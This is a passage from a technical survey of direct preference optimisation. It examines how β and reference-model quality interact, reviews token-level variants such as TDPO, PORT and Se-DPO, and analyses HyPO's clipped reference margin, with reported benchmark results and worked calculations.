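Placing the uncertainty set around the reward itself avoids this dependence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this by allowing any set of rewards within a fixed distance of the reward model's scores, regardless of the reference's probabilities. But hedging directly does not always improve results. In the paper's experiments, ordinary PPO reached a peak of 1.20 on a held-out "gold" reward. Maximising the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, while minimising the worst-case regret reached 1.43.

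### The claim that DPO is already robust to its reference

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, argue that DPO implicitly performs distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) around the reference. The paper's main proposal is Dr. DPO, a loss for wrongly ordered pairs, but it first considers what it calls pointwise noise: low-quality text in the fine-tuning data, which makes the reference unreliable. Its starting point is the problem

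maximise the average of r(x, y) over responses from π, subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ η.

Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier β for the constraint gives the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, and the usual derivation then leads to DPO. A larger radius η corresponds to a smaller β. The paper interprets the constraint as an uncertainty set and concludes that DPO guards against the worst distribution inside it.

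The derivation is sound, but the problem doesn't optimise against a worst case. DRO needs an adversary who works against the trainer, and here the only choice is the policy, which is chosen to maximise the reward. In the example, a radius of 0.109 permits policies that give the better response a probability between 0.04 and 0.40. Maximising the reward selects the policy at 0.40, whereas an adversary would select the one at 0.04.

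In an appendix, Wu, Xie and colleagues address the missing minimisation. They describe the maximisation as a search for the highest reward around the reference, and find the minimisation in the earlier RLHF stage that fits the reward model to the labels. But the two problems have different objectives and are solved one after the other, so neither is optimised against the worst case of the other. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, by contrast, the adversary increases the same loss that the policy is trained to reduce.

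The duality result shows that RLHF contains a worst case over rewards, but that worst case treats the reference as fixed. The rest of the claim is that a policy with a poor reference needs room to move away from it. That is reasonable, but it only describes what a small β ordinarily allows, and it gives no guarantee about errors in π_ref.

### A formula for β

The paper also gives an explicit relation between β and the radius:

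β*(η) = √( Var_ref[r] / (2η) ),

where Var_ref[r] is the variance of the reward over the reference's responses. It takes this from Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, who study learning from logged decisions, such as which advertisement a system showed. Their problem is a true worst case, in which an adversary reweights the logged examples to increase the cost.

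Faury and colleagues state the formula only as an approximation. Applied to rewards, the derivation begins with the dual problem, which is to choose β to minimise

βη + β log(average of exp(r/β) under the reference).

When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the logarithm is roughly mean/β + Var/(2β²). The quantity to minimise is then roughly βη + mean + Var/(2β), and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives β ≈ √(Var/(2η)). Wu, Xie and colleagues write this formula with an equals sign, although it is an approximation.

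In the two-response example, the approximation is less accurate at the larger radius. The reward variance under reference B is 0.16, so the formula gives β = 0.86 at η = 0.109, where the exact value is 1, and β = 0.22 at η = 1.607, where the exact value is 0.1. Any radius above log 5 ≈ 1.609 permits the policy that always gives the better response, so the constraint no longer matters and the exact β is zero, but the formula still gives a positive number.

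The formula is exact for normally distributed rewards. With a reward variance of 1, the common settings β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 correspond to radii of 50 and 5,000. At β = 0.01, the policy's average reward would be 100 standard deviations above the reference's. No realistic reward distribution stays normal that far out, so the formula can't be used to calculate a β in the range that DPO trainers use.

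The formula also doesn't measure noise in the reference. It depends on the reference only through the reward variance, and a higher variance gives a larger β. Suppose rewards are 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and poor fine-tuning data reduces the share of good answers from 90% to 50%. The variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, which increases β by two thirds if the radius is fixed. The formula gives a smaller β only if the trainer separately decides to make the radius at least 2.8 times as large for this reference. The paper assumes that more noise calls for a larger radius, but that doesn't follow from the formula.

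### Experiments with corrupted fine-tuning data

The experiments support a small β better than the theory does. In two settings, Wu, Xie and colleagues corrupted only the supervised fine-tuning stage and, according to their appendix, left the DPO data unchanged.

The first experiment used IMDB, a collection of film reviews, with GPT-2-large as the language model and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The clean fine-tuning data came from a fine-tuned GPT-2-large, and the noisy data came from the same model without fine-tuning. At β = 0.1, the authors report that the rewards of both DPO models converged beyond a KL divergence of 10 from the reference, and that the model with clean data did significantly better. They then varied β and the share of noisy data. With 100% noisy data, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1.

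The second setting used the HH dialogues with Pythia-2.8B. The noise came from replacing chosen responses in the fine-tuning data with the rejected ones. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses, and the paper's plot shows that the β with the highest win rate fell as the share of replaced responses rose. A separate table for the uncorrupted HH data gives win rates of 54.36% at β = 0.1 and 55.40% at β = 0.15. This fits the trend, which implies a larger β for a clean reference, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

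The results agree across the two settings, and the experiments deliberately change the reference instead of comparing references that happen to differ. Three things limit what we can conclude from the experiments.

The fine-tuned model was both the reference and the starting policy. A small β lets the policy move further from a bad start, which would help even if the reference did no harm. An experiment could separate the effects of the start and the reference by starting every policy from the clean model and corrupting only the reference.

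The description of the IMDB sweep is also inconsistent. The main text defines the noise level as the share of low-quality *pairs* in the training data, which would mean the DPO stage changed too, but according to the appendix it did not. The HH experiment doesn't have this problem.

The "noise" here is mostly bias, because fine-tuning on rejected responses makes them more probable and so lowers the reference margin Δ_ref across the dataset. Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimal margin then predicts the result without DRO. In the earlier example with 80% agreement and β = 0.1, the preference adds 13.9 to the margin. If corruption lowers Δ_ref by 10, the preference has to add 23.9 to reach the same optimum, which requires β = 0.058.

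A smaller β can help against random errors as well, although it doesn't remove them. Suppose the reference margins average zero but have random errors with a standard deviation of 20, and raters agree 80% of the time on every pair. The optimal policy ranks 76% of pairs correctly at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.05. Each margin is off by as much as before, but the contribution from the labels has doubled. (Both calculations assume perfect optimisation and are not from the paper.)

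### When the labels are noisy too

The practical rule is to lower β when the reference is poor, so that the reference constrains training less. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a suitable stronger reference works best with a much larger β. But a lower β also makes training rely more on the preference labels, so the rule assumes that the labels are reliable enough to justify this.

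*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends β = 0.2 for noisy data and reserves 0.01 for data that is "extremely clean". According to the guide, DPO memorises individual pairs, so wrong labels do lasting damage. This is a reason to raise β when the labels are noisy, which is compatible with lowering it when the reference is noisy.

The IMDB experiments also show that lowering β doesn't fix bad labels. When Wu, Xie and colleagues reversed 40% of the preference pairs, a lower β did not bring the model back to the level it reached with clean labels. If the reference is noisy and the labels are bad, β can only be a compromise between the two errors. It makes more sense to relabel some of the data or find a better reference first.

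β is also a single number for the whole dataset. Lowering it reduces the influence of the reference on the pairs where the reference was right as much as on those where it was wrong.

### How low β can go

Liu and colleagues' sweep shows a sharp drop at the smallest values of β, and other studies find milder harm at larger values. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested it on 22,267 questions. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 slightly increased the number of confident wrong answers, from 1,595 to 1,701 (7.2% to 7.6% of the questions). The expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.389.

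*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) is weaker evidence. It trained a Mistral model to write nursing notes and reported a perplexity (lower is better) of 14.20 at β = 0.01, 13.98 at 0.05 and 14.12 at 0.1. The reported uncertainty on each figure is nearly 3, so these results can't distinguish the three settings, though the paper suggests that 0.01 does not stabilise training enough.

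A very small β can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the policy almost where it started. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, traces this to the β in front of the DPO gradient. Write Δ for Δ_θ − Δ_ref. Halving β also halves the first update. If training effectively stops once the gradient's size, β · σ(−βΔ), falls below some tolerance τ, it stops at

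Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

When β is below 2τ, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start, so the policy barely moves. The policy moves farthest at about β = 4.6τ and less far as β increases beyond that.

Kruzhilov tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, using plain stochastic gradient descent and five random seeds. The final KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but at the smallest values of β the policy stayed close to the reference. The estimated tolerance was about 0.0006, so on this account training has almost no effect below β ≈ 0.0012. That threshold depends on the training setup. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradients, partly hide the effect, although it reappeared with AdamW at very small β.

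A poor result at a low β could mean either that the policy has drifted too far from the reference or that the updates were too small. The trainer can distinguish the two by measuring the KL divergence from the reference on newly sampled responses. If the divergence is large, β should go up. If it is close to zero, the trainer should raise the learning rate before concluding anything about β.

Validation loss can't replace this measurement when choosing β, because DPO's loss depends only on the product βΔ. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback experiments, a run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 had nearly the same validation loss as one with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. But their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by about 14 points.

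Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which gives

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

This has the same optimum as DPO, but β no longer scales the first update, and the loss responds to the margin itself. It did not produce better models than DPO with a matching learning rate, and the paper doesn't claim that it should. It is useful during the sweep, because a trainer who lowers β to compensate for a noisy reference no longer lowers the effective learning rate without noticing.

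## Token-level and sequence-level constraints

DPO compares the policy with the reference over whole responses, and a single β sets the strength of that comparison for every token. But a policy can stay close to the reference overall while moving far from it at a few tokens. The reference's errors also arise at individual tokens, and only their sum enters the DPO loss. Several methods therefore measure the distance between the two models at each token, although most of them protect against something other than an unreliable reference.

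### Sequential KL

At every point in a response, the policy and the reference each have a probability distribution over the next token. Sequential KL adds up the divergences between these distributions along a given response. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, define it for two models π_1 and π_2 as

SeqKL(y; π_1 ‖ π_2) = sum over positions t of KL(π_1(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_2(·|x, y_<t)),

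where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The response fixes the path, but each term averages over all the tokens that π_1 might have written next, not only the one that appears in y.

The chain rule of probability links this sum to the KL divergence between whole-response distributions:

1. The log-ratio of a response, log(π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)), is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.
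2. Averaging the left side over responses drawn from the reference gives KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), by definition.
3. On the right side, hold the tokens before position t fixed. The reference draws the next token from its own distribution, so the average of the t-th log-ratio is the KL divergence at that position.

Sequential KL, averaged over responses drawn from the reference, is therefore equal to the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses.

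Whether the average log-ratio matches the KL divergence depends on which model generates the responses. Suppose that at one position the reference gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, while the policy gives each 0.5. The KL divergence there is 0.37. The log-ratio is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. It averages 0.37 if the reference generates the text, since A then appears 90% of the time, but −0.51 if the policy does, since A then appears half the time.

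In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) use the same identity to improve KL estimates. The usual estimate averages the log-ratios of sampled responses. It is unbiased if the samples come from the first of the two models, but it is noisy and can even be negative. Amini and colleagues replace each token's log-ratio with the full divergence at that position, and prove that the new estimate is also unbiased and never has higher variance.

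### Token-level DPO

Zeng and colleagues noticed that when they trained a model with DPO on film reviews, sequential KL grew faster for rejected responses than for chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, controls this gap.

The token-level derivation starts with the RLHF objective for single tokens. At each position, the policy maximises the expected advantage of the next token minus β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). A token's advantage is the reward expected from the response if it continues with that token, minus the average over the tokens the reference would write there. As in DPO, the optimal policy contains a normalising constant, Z. Z cancels between the two responses in DPO, but here it depends on the preceding tokens, which differ between the responses, so it does not cancel.

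Using advantages solves this, because subtracting the reference's average also subtracts β log Z. It leaves a KL term behind:

advantage of y_t = β log(π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)) + β KL(π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(·|x, y_<t)).

Summing over the tokens and applying the Bradley–Terry model gives the first version of the loss, TDPO1:

L = −log σ(u − δ), where

u = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) and

δ = β · SeqKL(y_l; π_ref ‖ π_θ) − β · SeqKL(y_w; π_ref ‖ π_θ).

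This is the DPO loss with an extra margin δ, which is positive if the policy has moved further from the reference along the rejected response. The policy can lower δ by returning towards the reference along the rejected response, but also by moving further away along the chosen one. Zeng and colleagues considered the second route a threat to stable training, so TDPO2 closes it:

L = −log σ(u − α · δ_2), where

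δ_2 = β · SeqKL(y_l; π_ref ‖ π_θ) − sg[β · SeqKL(y_w; π_ref ‖ π_θ)].

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a term's value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. With α = 1, the two losses have the same value but different gradients.

The original experiments used models that are now old. With GPT-2 Large on film reviews, both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward than DPO at the same sequential KL, though large values of α made the reward harder to raise. With Pythia-2.8B on the HH dialogues, TDPO1 was hardly more accurate than DPO (60.1% against 59.4%), while TDPO2 with α = 0.5 reached 67.3%. The entropy of the generated answers, a measure of diversity, was 3.2 with DPO, 4.7 with TDPO1 and 4.9 with TDPO2.

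Later comparisons are less favourable. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained larger models with both methods and averaged the scores on six tests of general ability. Wu and colleagues compared TDPO with their own method, AlphaDPO, on AlpacaEval 2.

| Comparison | DPO | TDPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH accuracy, Pythia-2.8B (Zeng and colleagues) | 59.4 | 67.3 |
| General ability, Mistral-7B (Nguyen and colleagues) | 59.3 | 58.4 |
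| General ability, Llama-3-8B (Nguyen and colleagues) | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 LC, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Wu and colleagues) | 51.9 | 52.8 |

TDPO's deficit on Mistral comes entirely from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where it scored 28.7 to DPO's 34.9. Its gain in diversity doesn't clearly hold in other tests either. On 100 UltraFeedback prompts, Nguyen and colleagues group TDPO with DPO among the methods whose samples became more alike.

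TDPO limits how far the policy drifts from the reference, but it doesn't protect against errors in the reference itself. DPO uses only the reference's probabilities for tokens in the data, whereas TDPO uses the reference's whole next-token distribution at every position. If that distribution is poor, the sequential KL term along the rejected response pulls the policy back towards it.

The extra term also makes it impractical to compute the reference column once before training. For a pair containing 350 tokens in total and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the term requires about 45 million reference probabilities, whereas DPO requires only one margin.

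### How token errors add up

The interval hedge described earlier needs a radius for the error in the reference margin. One way to get this radius is to bound the error on each token. The calculations here are arithmetic and do not come from the papers.

If every token's log-probability may be wrong by up to e, the log-probability of a whole response may be wrong by up to e times its length, and the margin between two responses by up to e times their combined length. For example, if e = 0.02 (an error of about 2% in each probability), the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 150, the margin may be wrong by up to 0.02 × 350 = 7. At β = 0.1, an error of 7 could change a pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.67.

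An error of 7 requires every token in the chosen response to be wrong in one direction and every token in the rejected response to be wrong in the other. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the margin's error has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √350 ≈ 0.37, which changes the weight by less than 0.01. The gap grows with length, so a token-wise worst case is very conservative for long responses. For two responses of 2,000 tokens each, the worst case is 80 and the standard deviation is about 1.3.

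A middle course is to keep the limit on each token but assume that the errors are independent and average zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of limited random quantities, then implies that the error in the 350-token example exceeds 1.02 at most 5% of the time. A trainer who accepts that risk can use a radius of about 1 instead of 7.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If any two errors within the same response have a correlation of 0.05, and the two responses' errors remain independent, the standard deviation rises from 0.37 to about 1.2. An error of 0.02 in the same direction on every token of both responses mostly cancels, leaving 0.02 × 50 = 1 because the responses differ in length by 50 tokens.

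*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It found that the noise in tokens' log-ratios during DPO training had a correlation below 0.05 between adjacent tokens. The noise was also larger where the reference was less certain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But the paper estimated the size of the noise from how much each token's log-ratio varied between training checkpoints. A frozen reference has the same errors at every checkpoint, so this measures fluctuations in the policy. The earlier method of comparing two fine-tuning runs is more direct, and it includes any correlation between tokens.

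A sequence-level constraint is looser than a token-level one. If a model's log-probability is within e of the reference's on every token, it is within e times the length on the whole response, but the reverse does not hold. Differences of +5 on one token and −5 on another add up to zero, even though the model gives the first token 148 times the reference's probability and the second 1/148 of it.

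Token-level errors that cancel out over a sequence do no harm in a DPO reference, because the loss uses only the summed log-probabilities. They can do a lot of harm in the policy, which generates text from the individual token probabilities. Sequence-level constraints are therefore a natural way to describe errors in a DPO reference, but a weak way to control what the policy does.

### AlphaDPO's sequence-level shortcut

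Wu and colleagues connect the two levels in AlphaDPO, which adjusts the target margin separately for each pair. Their Lemma 4.1 states that TDPO's extra margin is approximately

δ ≈ M, where M = β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref).

They obtain this by replacing each sequential KL with the log-ratio of the whole response, log(π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x)). They argue that M is preferable because it takes less computation and is more robust to token-level noise in the reference. M clearly does take less computation, since DPO already computes both margins, but the robustness claim does not follow from the lemma.

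A response's log-ratio is an unbiased estimate of the average sequential KL only if the response is a random draw from the reference. Wu and colleagues came close to this by training on answers that the starting model had written, but a scoring model had picked the best and worst answers for each prompt, so the selected answers were not random draws. With data from other models, there is no reason to expect the average log-ratio to match the average sequential KL.

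Even when responses are drawn at random, the estimate for a single response can be far off. Suppose that at each of 200 positions the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the policy gives them 0.85 and 0.15. The sequential KL is 2.2 for every response, but the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 2.0 around that value.

The proof in the paper's appendix does not fill the gap. It assumes that the reference "has large errors" and uses this to justify replacing the average over the reference's next token with a uniform average over the vocabulary. That uniform average is not the log-ratio of the token that appears in the response, and unlike a KL divergence it can be negative. The proof also writes the approximation as log(π_θ/π_ref), where the main text has log(π_ref/π_θ). This leads to −M, which the proof then rewrites as +M. The final sign agrees with the main text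 only because the two sign changes cancel.

The terms δ and M also cannot be interchangeable. Because M is the same quantity as u, the first term in TDPO1, replacing δ with M would turn the loss into −log σ(u − u) = log 2 for every policy, leaving nothing to train. But TDPO1 does train, and Zeng and colleagues found it at least as accurate as DPO. AlphaDPO avoids this constant loss because it subtracts only a small, rescaled share of M and blocks its gradient.

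As for token noise, small random errors should affect M more than δ, because sequential KL averages over the vocabulary. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose noise changes the reference's values to 0.88 and 0.12. The log-ratio changes by 0.02 if the first token appears and by 0.18 if the second does. The KL divergence at that position changes by only 0.007. (This calculation is not from the paper, and larger errors could behave differently.)

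One experiment by Wu and colleagues does favour M. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original TDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 52.8, while AlphaDPO reached 56.9 with δ as its adjustment and 58.7 with M. They attribute the 1.8-point gap between δ and M to token-level errors in a suboptimal reference. But the gap is small and comes from one model, and the experiment did not vary the quality of the reference. Most of the improvement over TDPO came from other parts of AlphaDPO, such as length normalisation.

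The lemma supports using M as a heuristic that takes little compute. Both M and δ tend to become positive during training, M because the policy learns the labels and δ because sequential KL grows faster along rejected responses, as Zeng and colleagues observed. A trainer could check how well they agree by correlating them on a few hundred pairs.

The lemma has no error term, so it doesn't provide a bound or guarantee that limiting M limits sequential KL. The measured curves are better evidence for KL control. As AlphaDPO's adjustment grew stronger, its KL divergence stayed level or fell slightly compared with SimPO's.

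### What a sequence-level constraint lets through

The opposite risk is that a constraint on whole responses leaves individual tokens too free. Liu and colleagues looked for this in their DPO models, which they trained with different values of β. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the average difference between its log-probability under the trained model and under the reference, using the responses in the UltraFeedback validation set.

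Most tokens became somewhat less probable, but a small group changed much more than the rest. Lowering β enlarged this group, which includes the tokens mentioned earlier whose probability fell by a factor of about e^10, or 22,000. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-sequence token was the worst affected, and its probability fell further when β was smaller. Answers became longer because the model was less likely to end them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sequence-level constraint does not effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

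The direction of the KL divergence helps to explain why. Suppose the reference ends an answer at some point with probability 0.5 and the policy lowers this by a factor of 22,000. The RLHF penalty uses KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which averages over what the policy writes. It rises by 0.69 at that position and would rise no further even if the probability fell to zero. TDPO uses KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which averages over what the reference would have written and rises by 4.65. These figures are again calculated, not reported in either paper. A token-level penalty in this direction is therefore a reasonable remedy when the end-of-sequence probability collapses, provided the reference ends its answers at sensible places.

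In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reference-free variant gave the end-of-sequence token even more extreme probabilities than DPO did, yet distinguished less between the ends of chosen and rejected responses. So even a loose sequence-level constraint controlled this token's probabilities better than no constraint.

### Newer token-level methods

Work since 2025 has mostly moved from constraining tokens to weighting them. The loss uses a weighted sum of the tokens' policy–reference log-ratios instead of a plain sum. The methods are based on different assumptions about what an unusual token means.

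*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses wrong labels. It ranks all the token probabilities in a batch and compares the ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens at each position. If the rejected token ranks much higher, PORT treats this as a sign of label noise and gives the position less weight. With the paper's settings, the weights range from about 1.1 to 2.0.

The method was tested on the harmlessness part of the HH data with a share of the labels reversed, and the metric was how often a separate model classified the answers as safe. The comparison includes sequence-level methods such as β-DPO, which adapts β to the quality of each batch.

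| Labels reversed | DPO | β-DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

PORT's lead over β-DPO grows as the labels get noisier, which is good evidence for weighting tokens when labels are unreliable. PORT's results are less convincing on Qwen3-4B with the AlpacaFarm data, where it won 53.6% of comparisons and a method that filters whole pairs won 53.8%.

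PORT could worsen the effect of a bad reference. Its weights come from the policy, which usually starts as a copy of the reference. On a pessimistic pair with a correct label, PORT treats the policy's preference for the rejected response as evidence against the label and gives the pair less weight, even though the pair needs more training.

*GAW-PO* (2026) changes only how the rejected response is penalised. It gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for tokens whose penalty seems likely to interfere with preferred behaviour. DPO gives every token a weight of 1, so GAW-PO never pushes a rejected token down harder than DPO would. *TAB-PO* (2026) instead protects tokens in the chosen response. It is meant for structured output that has to follow a fixed scheme, and it aims to stop preference training from further lowering the probability of required tokens when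 that probability is already too low. Both methods address damage that training does to particular tokens, as Liu and colleagues found, rather than errors in the reference.

Se-DPO comes closest to hedging against noise in the log-ratios themselves. Zhao, Wang and Wu ask which weights minimise the variance of the weighted sum while preserving its signal. If the noise is independent across tokens, the answer is

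weight of token t ∝ (size of its true reward) / (variance of its noise).

If two tokens have equal rewards but one has noise with twice the standard deviation, the noisier token should get a quarter of the other's weight. Neither the reward nor the noise is observable, so the method uses the size of the token's log-ratio in place of the reward and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution as a guide to the noise. A small network learns to combine these two signals during training.

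On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Se-DPO won 50.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons without length control, compared with 40.8% for DPO. It also improved on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 36.2% to 43.3%. But the gain is not general, since its score on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10.

The entropy signal can detect when the reference is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong. If the reference differs from the starting policy, a confident mistake produces a large log-ratio and low entropy, so the formula gives that token a high weight. Unequal weights also interfere with the way errors in the reference can cancel in DPO. Errors of +5 and −5 cancel in a plain sum, but with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 they leave an error of 5.

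Nguyen and colleagues object that TDPO still assumes a preference between whole responses and only spreads it over the tokens. Their method, TBPO, instead applies a Bradley–Terry model at each position, comparing the next token of the chosen response with that of the rejected one. Because the two tokens follow different text, the loss needs a correction for how good each response is so far. One version learns this correction with a small additional network, and the other estimates it from the KL divergence between the reference and the policy.

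On the six tests of general ability, the two versions averaged 61.0 and 60.7 with Mistral-7B, compared with 59.3 for DPO. With Llama-3-8B, they averaged 70.4 and 70.5, compared with 66.2 for DPO. These are solid gains, but the preference model behind them is hard to take literally. It multiplies the probabilities from all positions, so two equally good responses of 150 tokens would each beat the other with probability 2^(−150), when that probability should be one half. Nguyen and colleagues more fairly describe the objective as a surrogate. The loss also covers only as many tokens as the shorter response has, so it always leaves out the end-of-sequence token of the longer one.

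## Changing the reference margin pair by pair: HyPO and AlphaDPO

Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence on every pair, including the pairs it ranks well. Two methods adjust that influence for each pair separately. HyPO, by Yuan and colleagues, ignores the reference margin when the reference prefers the rejected response. AlphaDPO, by Wu and colleagues, starts from SimPO's fixed target margin and shifts it for each pair according to how far the policy has moved from the reference.

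### HyPO's loss

HyPO replaces the reference margin in the DPO loss with a clipped one:

L = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − max(Δ_ref, γ))).

The threshold γ is 0 by default. If a pair's reference margin is above γ, the loss is ordinary DPO. Otherwise, the loss replaces the margin with γ. Yuan and colleagues report that scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct stay stable for thresholds around zero.

A smooth version replaces the maximum with

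γ + (1/k) · log(1 + e^(k(Δ_ref − γ))),

where a larger k gives a sharper bend. (The paper writes k as α, which has a different meaning in AlphaDPO.) This is the same function as the smoothed margin in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, though the two papers derive it differently. With k = 1, 10 and 100, HyPO's length-controlled win rate (LC) was 48.3, 49.5 and 49.6.

Yuan and colleagues take these scores as evidence that k hardly matters. The scores also give a rough idea of the noise in the experiments. Going from k = 100 to k = 1 raises the clipped margin by at most 0.69, which at β = 0.1 changes a pair's weight by less than 0.02. A change that small is unlikely to lower the score by 1.3 points, so differences of that size can probably arise by chance.

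The full method has two more ingredients, both mentioned earlier: the home advantage, h = 10, and a better reference, which has already had SimPO training. In pseudocode, the loss for one pair is:

```
policy_margin = logp_policy(chosen) - logp_policy(rejected)
ref_margin    = logp_ref(chosen) - logp_ref(rejected)
target        = max(ref_margin, gamma) + h    # DPO uses ref_margin
loss          = -log_sigmoid(beta * (policy_margin - target))
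```

Because the reference model is frozen, a trainer can store the reference margins in advance, edit them once, and then run unmodified DPO.

### What clipping achieves by itself

Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of the clip by training the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B checkpoint on UltraFeedback twice, once with DPO and once with HyPO. Both runs used the ordinary SFT reference, β = 0.01, a learning rate of 5 × 10^(−7) and no home advantage. The agreement rate, which is the policy's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. On AlpacaEval prompts, the judge preferred the HyPO model's answer to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. The sampling error on that figure is under 2 points with about 800 prompts, so the lead is unlikely to be due to which prompts were sampled, although each method had only one run. Training took 7.1 hours with one method and 7.2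 with the other.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a more familiar remedy, combining DPO with an SFT loss on the chosen response. They tested five weights for the SFT loss and kept the best.

| Method | LC | Raw win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9% |
| DPO with SFT loss | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3% |
| HyPO, clipping only | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4% |

The paper's explanation for the gain is premature satisfaction, the fading of the training signal described earlier. At β = 0.01, this can explain only part of the gain. By Chen and colleagues' formula, 80% agreement among raters puts the optimal margin 139 above the reference margin at that β, so perfectly trained DPO would misrank a pair only if its reference margin were below −139. Very few pairs are that low if the margins spread about as widely as the standard deviation of 46.69 given earlier for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.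 The real run ranked only 55.9% of pairs correctly after its single epoch, so it stopped far short of that optimum.

A likelier explanation is that the clip changes which pairs the policy learns from along the way. DPO starts every pair at weight 0.5. On a pair with a reference margin of −50, HyPO starts at σ(0.5) = 0.62, so from the first step the policy gets a larger push on the pairs it ranks wrongly. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

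Clipping summed margins may also favour long answers. A long chosen response tends to make Δ_ref negative whatever its quality, so HyPO gives many pairs extra weight just because the chosen response is longer. The raw win rate rose by 6.6 points and the length-controlled win rate by 4.5, which fits this explanation. Yuan and colleagues avoid length normalisation because they consider it sensitive to its settings, although their conference slides list average log-probabilities as a possible addition to HyPO. Clipping the per-token margin would directly test how much of the gain comes from length.

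### The full method on four models

Yuan and colleagues compared full HyPO with eight other methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which reports a raw win rate against an older GPT-4 model. HyPO scored highest in every column of their comparison. The table leaves out six of the eight other methods.

| Starting model | DPO, LC | SimPO, LC | HyPO, LC | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard | HyPO, Arena-Hard |
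|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 32.8 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 20.5 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 35.2 |

The paper's headline figure is a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO. It is the mean of twelve relative gains, from three measures on four models, and low baselines inflate it. For instance, the rise from 7.9 to 13.9 on Arena-Hard counts as a 76% gain. The average absolute gain is 8.9 points.

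HyPO's lead over SimPO is less even. On Mistral-7B Instruct, HyPO is only 0.5 points ahead in LC but 7.9 ahead in raw win rate (47.9 against 40.0), which again suggests part of its advantage comes from longer answers.

HyPO also outperformed DPO and SimPO outside the main setup. When Yuan and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, HyPO scored 22.3 in LC, compared with 16.2 for DPO and 18.6 for SimPO. It also led on Qwen2.5-7B (38.0, against 27.9 for DPO and 33.7 for SimPO) and on the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo (55.7, against 50.4 and 52.1).

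Yuan and colleagues also ran six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and HyPO had the best average on three of the four main models. But on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 49.7 on Llama-3-8B Base, 5 points below DPO. On the Instruct version it scored 70.3, compared with 73.5 for DPO and 74.8 for the model before preference training.

### How much of the gain comes from clipping

In an ablation, the paper averages LC and raw win rate over the two Llama models. Removing the home advantage lowers this average by 1.5 points, removing the better reference lowers it by 4.1, and removing both lowers it by 4.2. Standard DPO is 8.9 points below the full method.

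Clipping alone therefore improves on DPO by 4.7 points, and the two additions together contribute another 4.2. The corresponding averages show how the additions interact.

| Clipped loss | Ordinary SFT reference | SimPO-trained reference |
|---|---|---|
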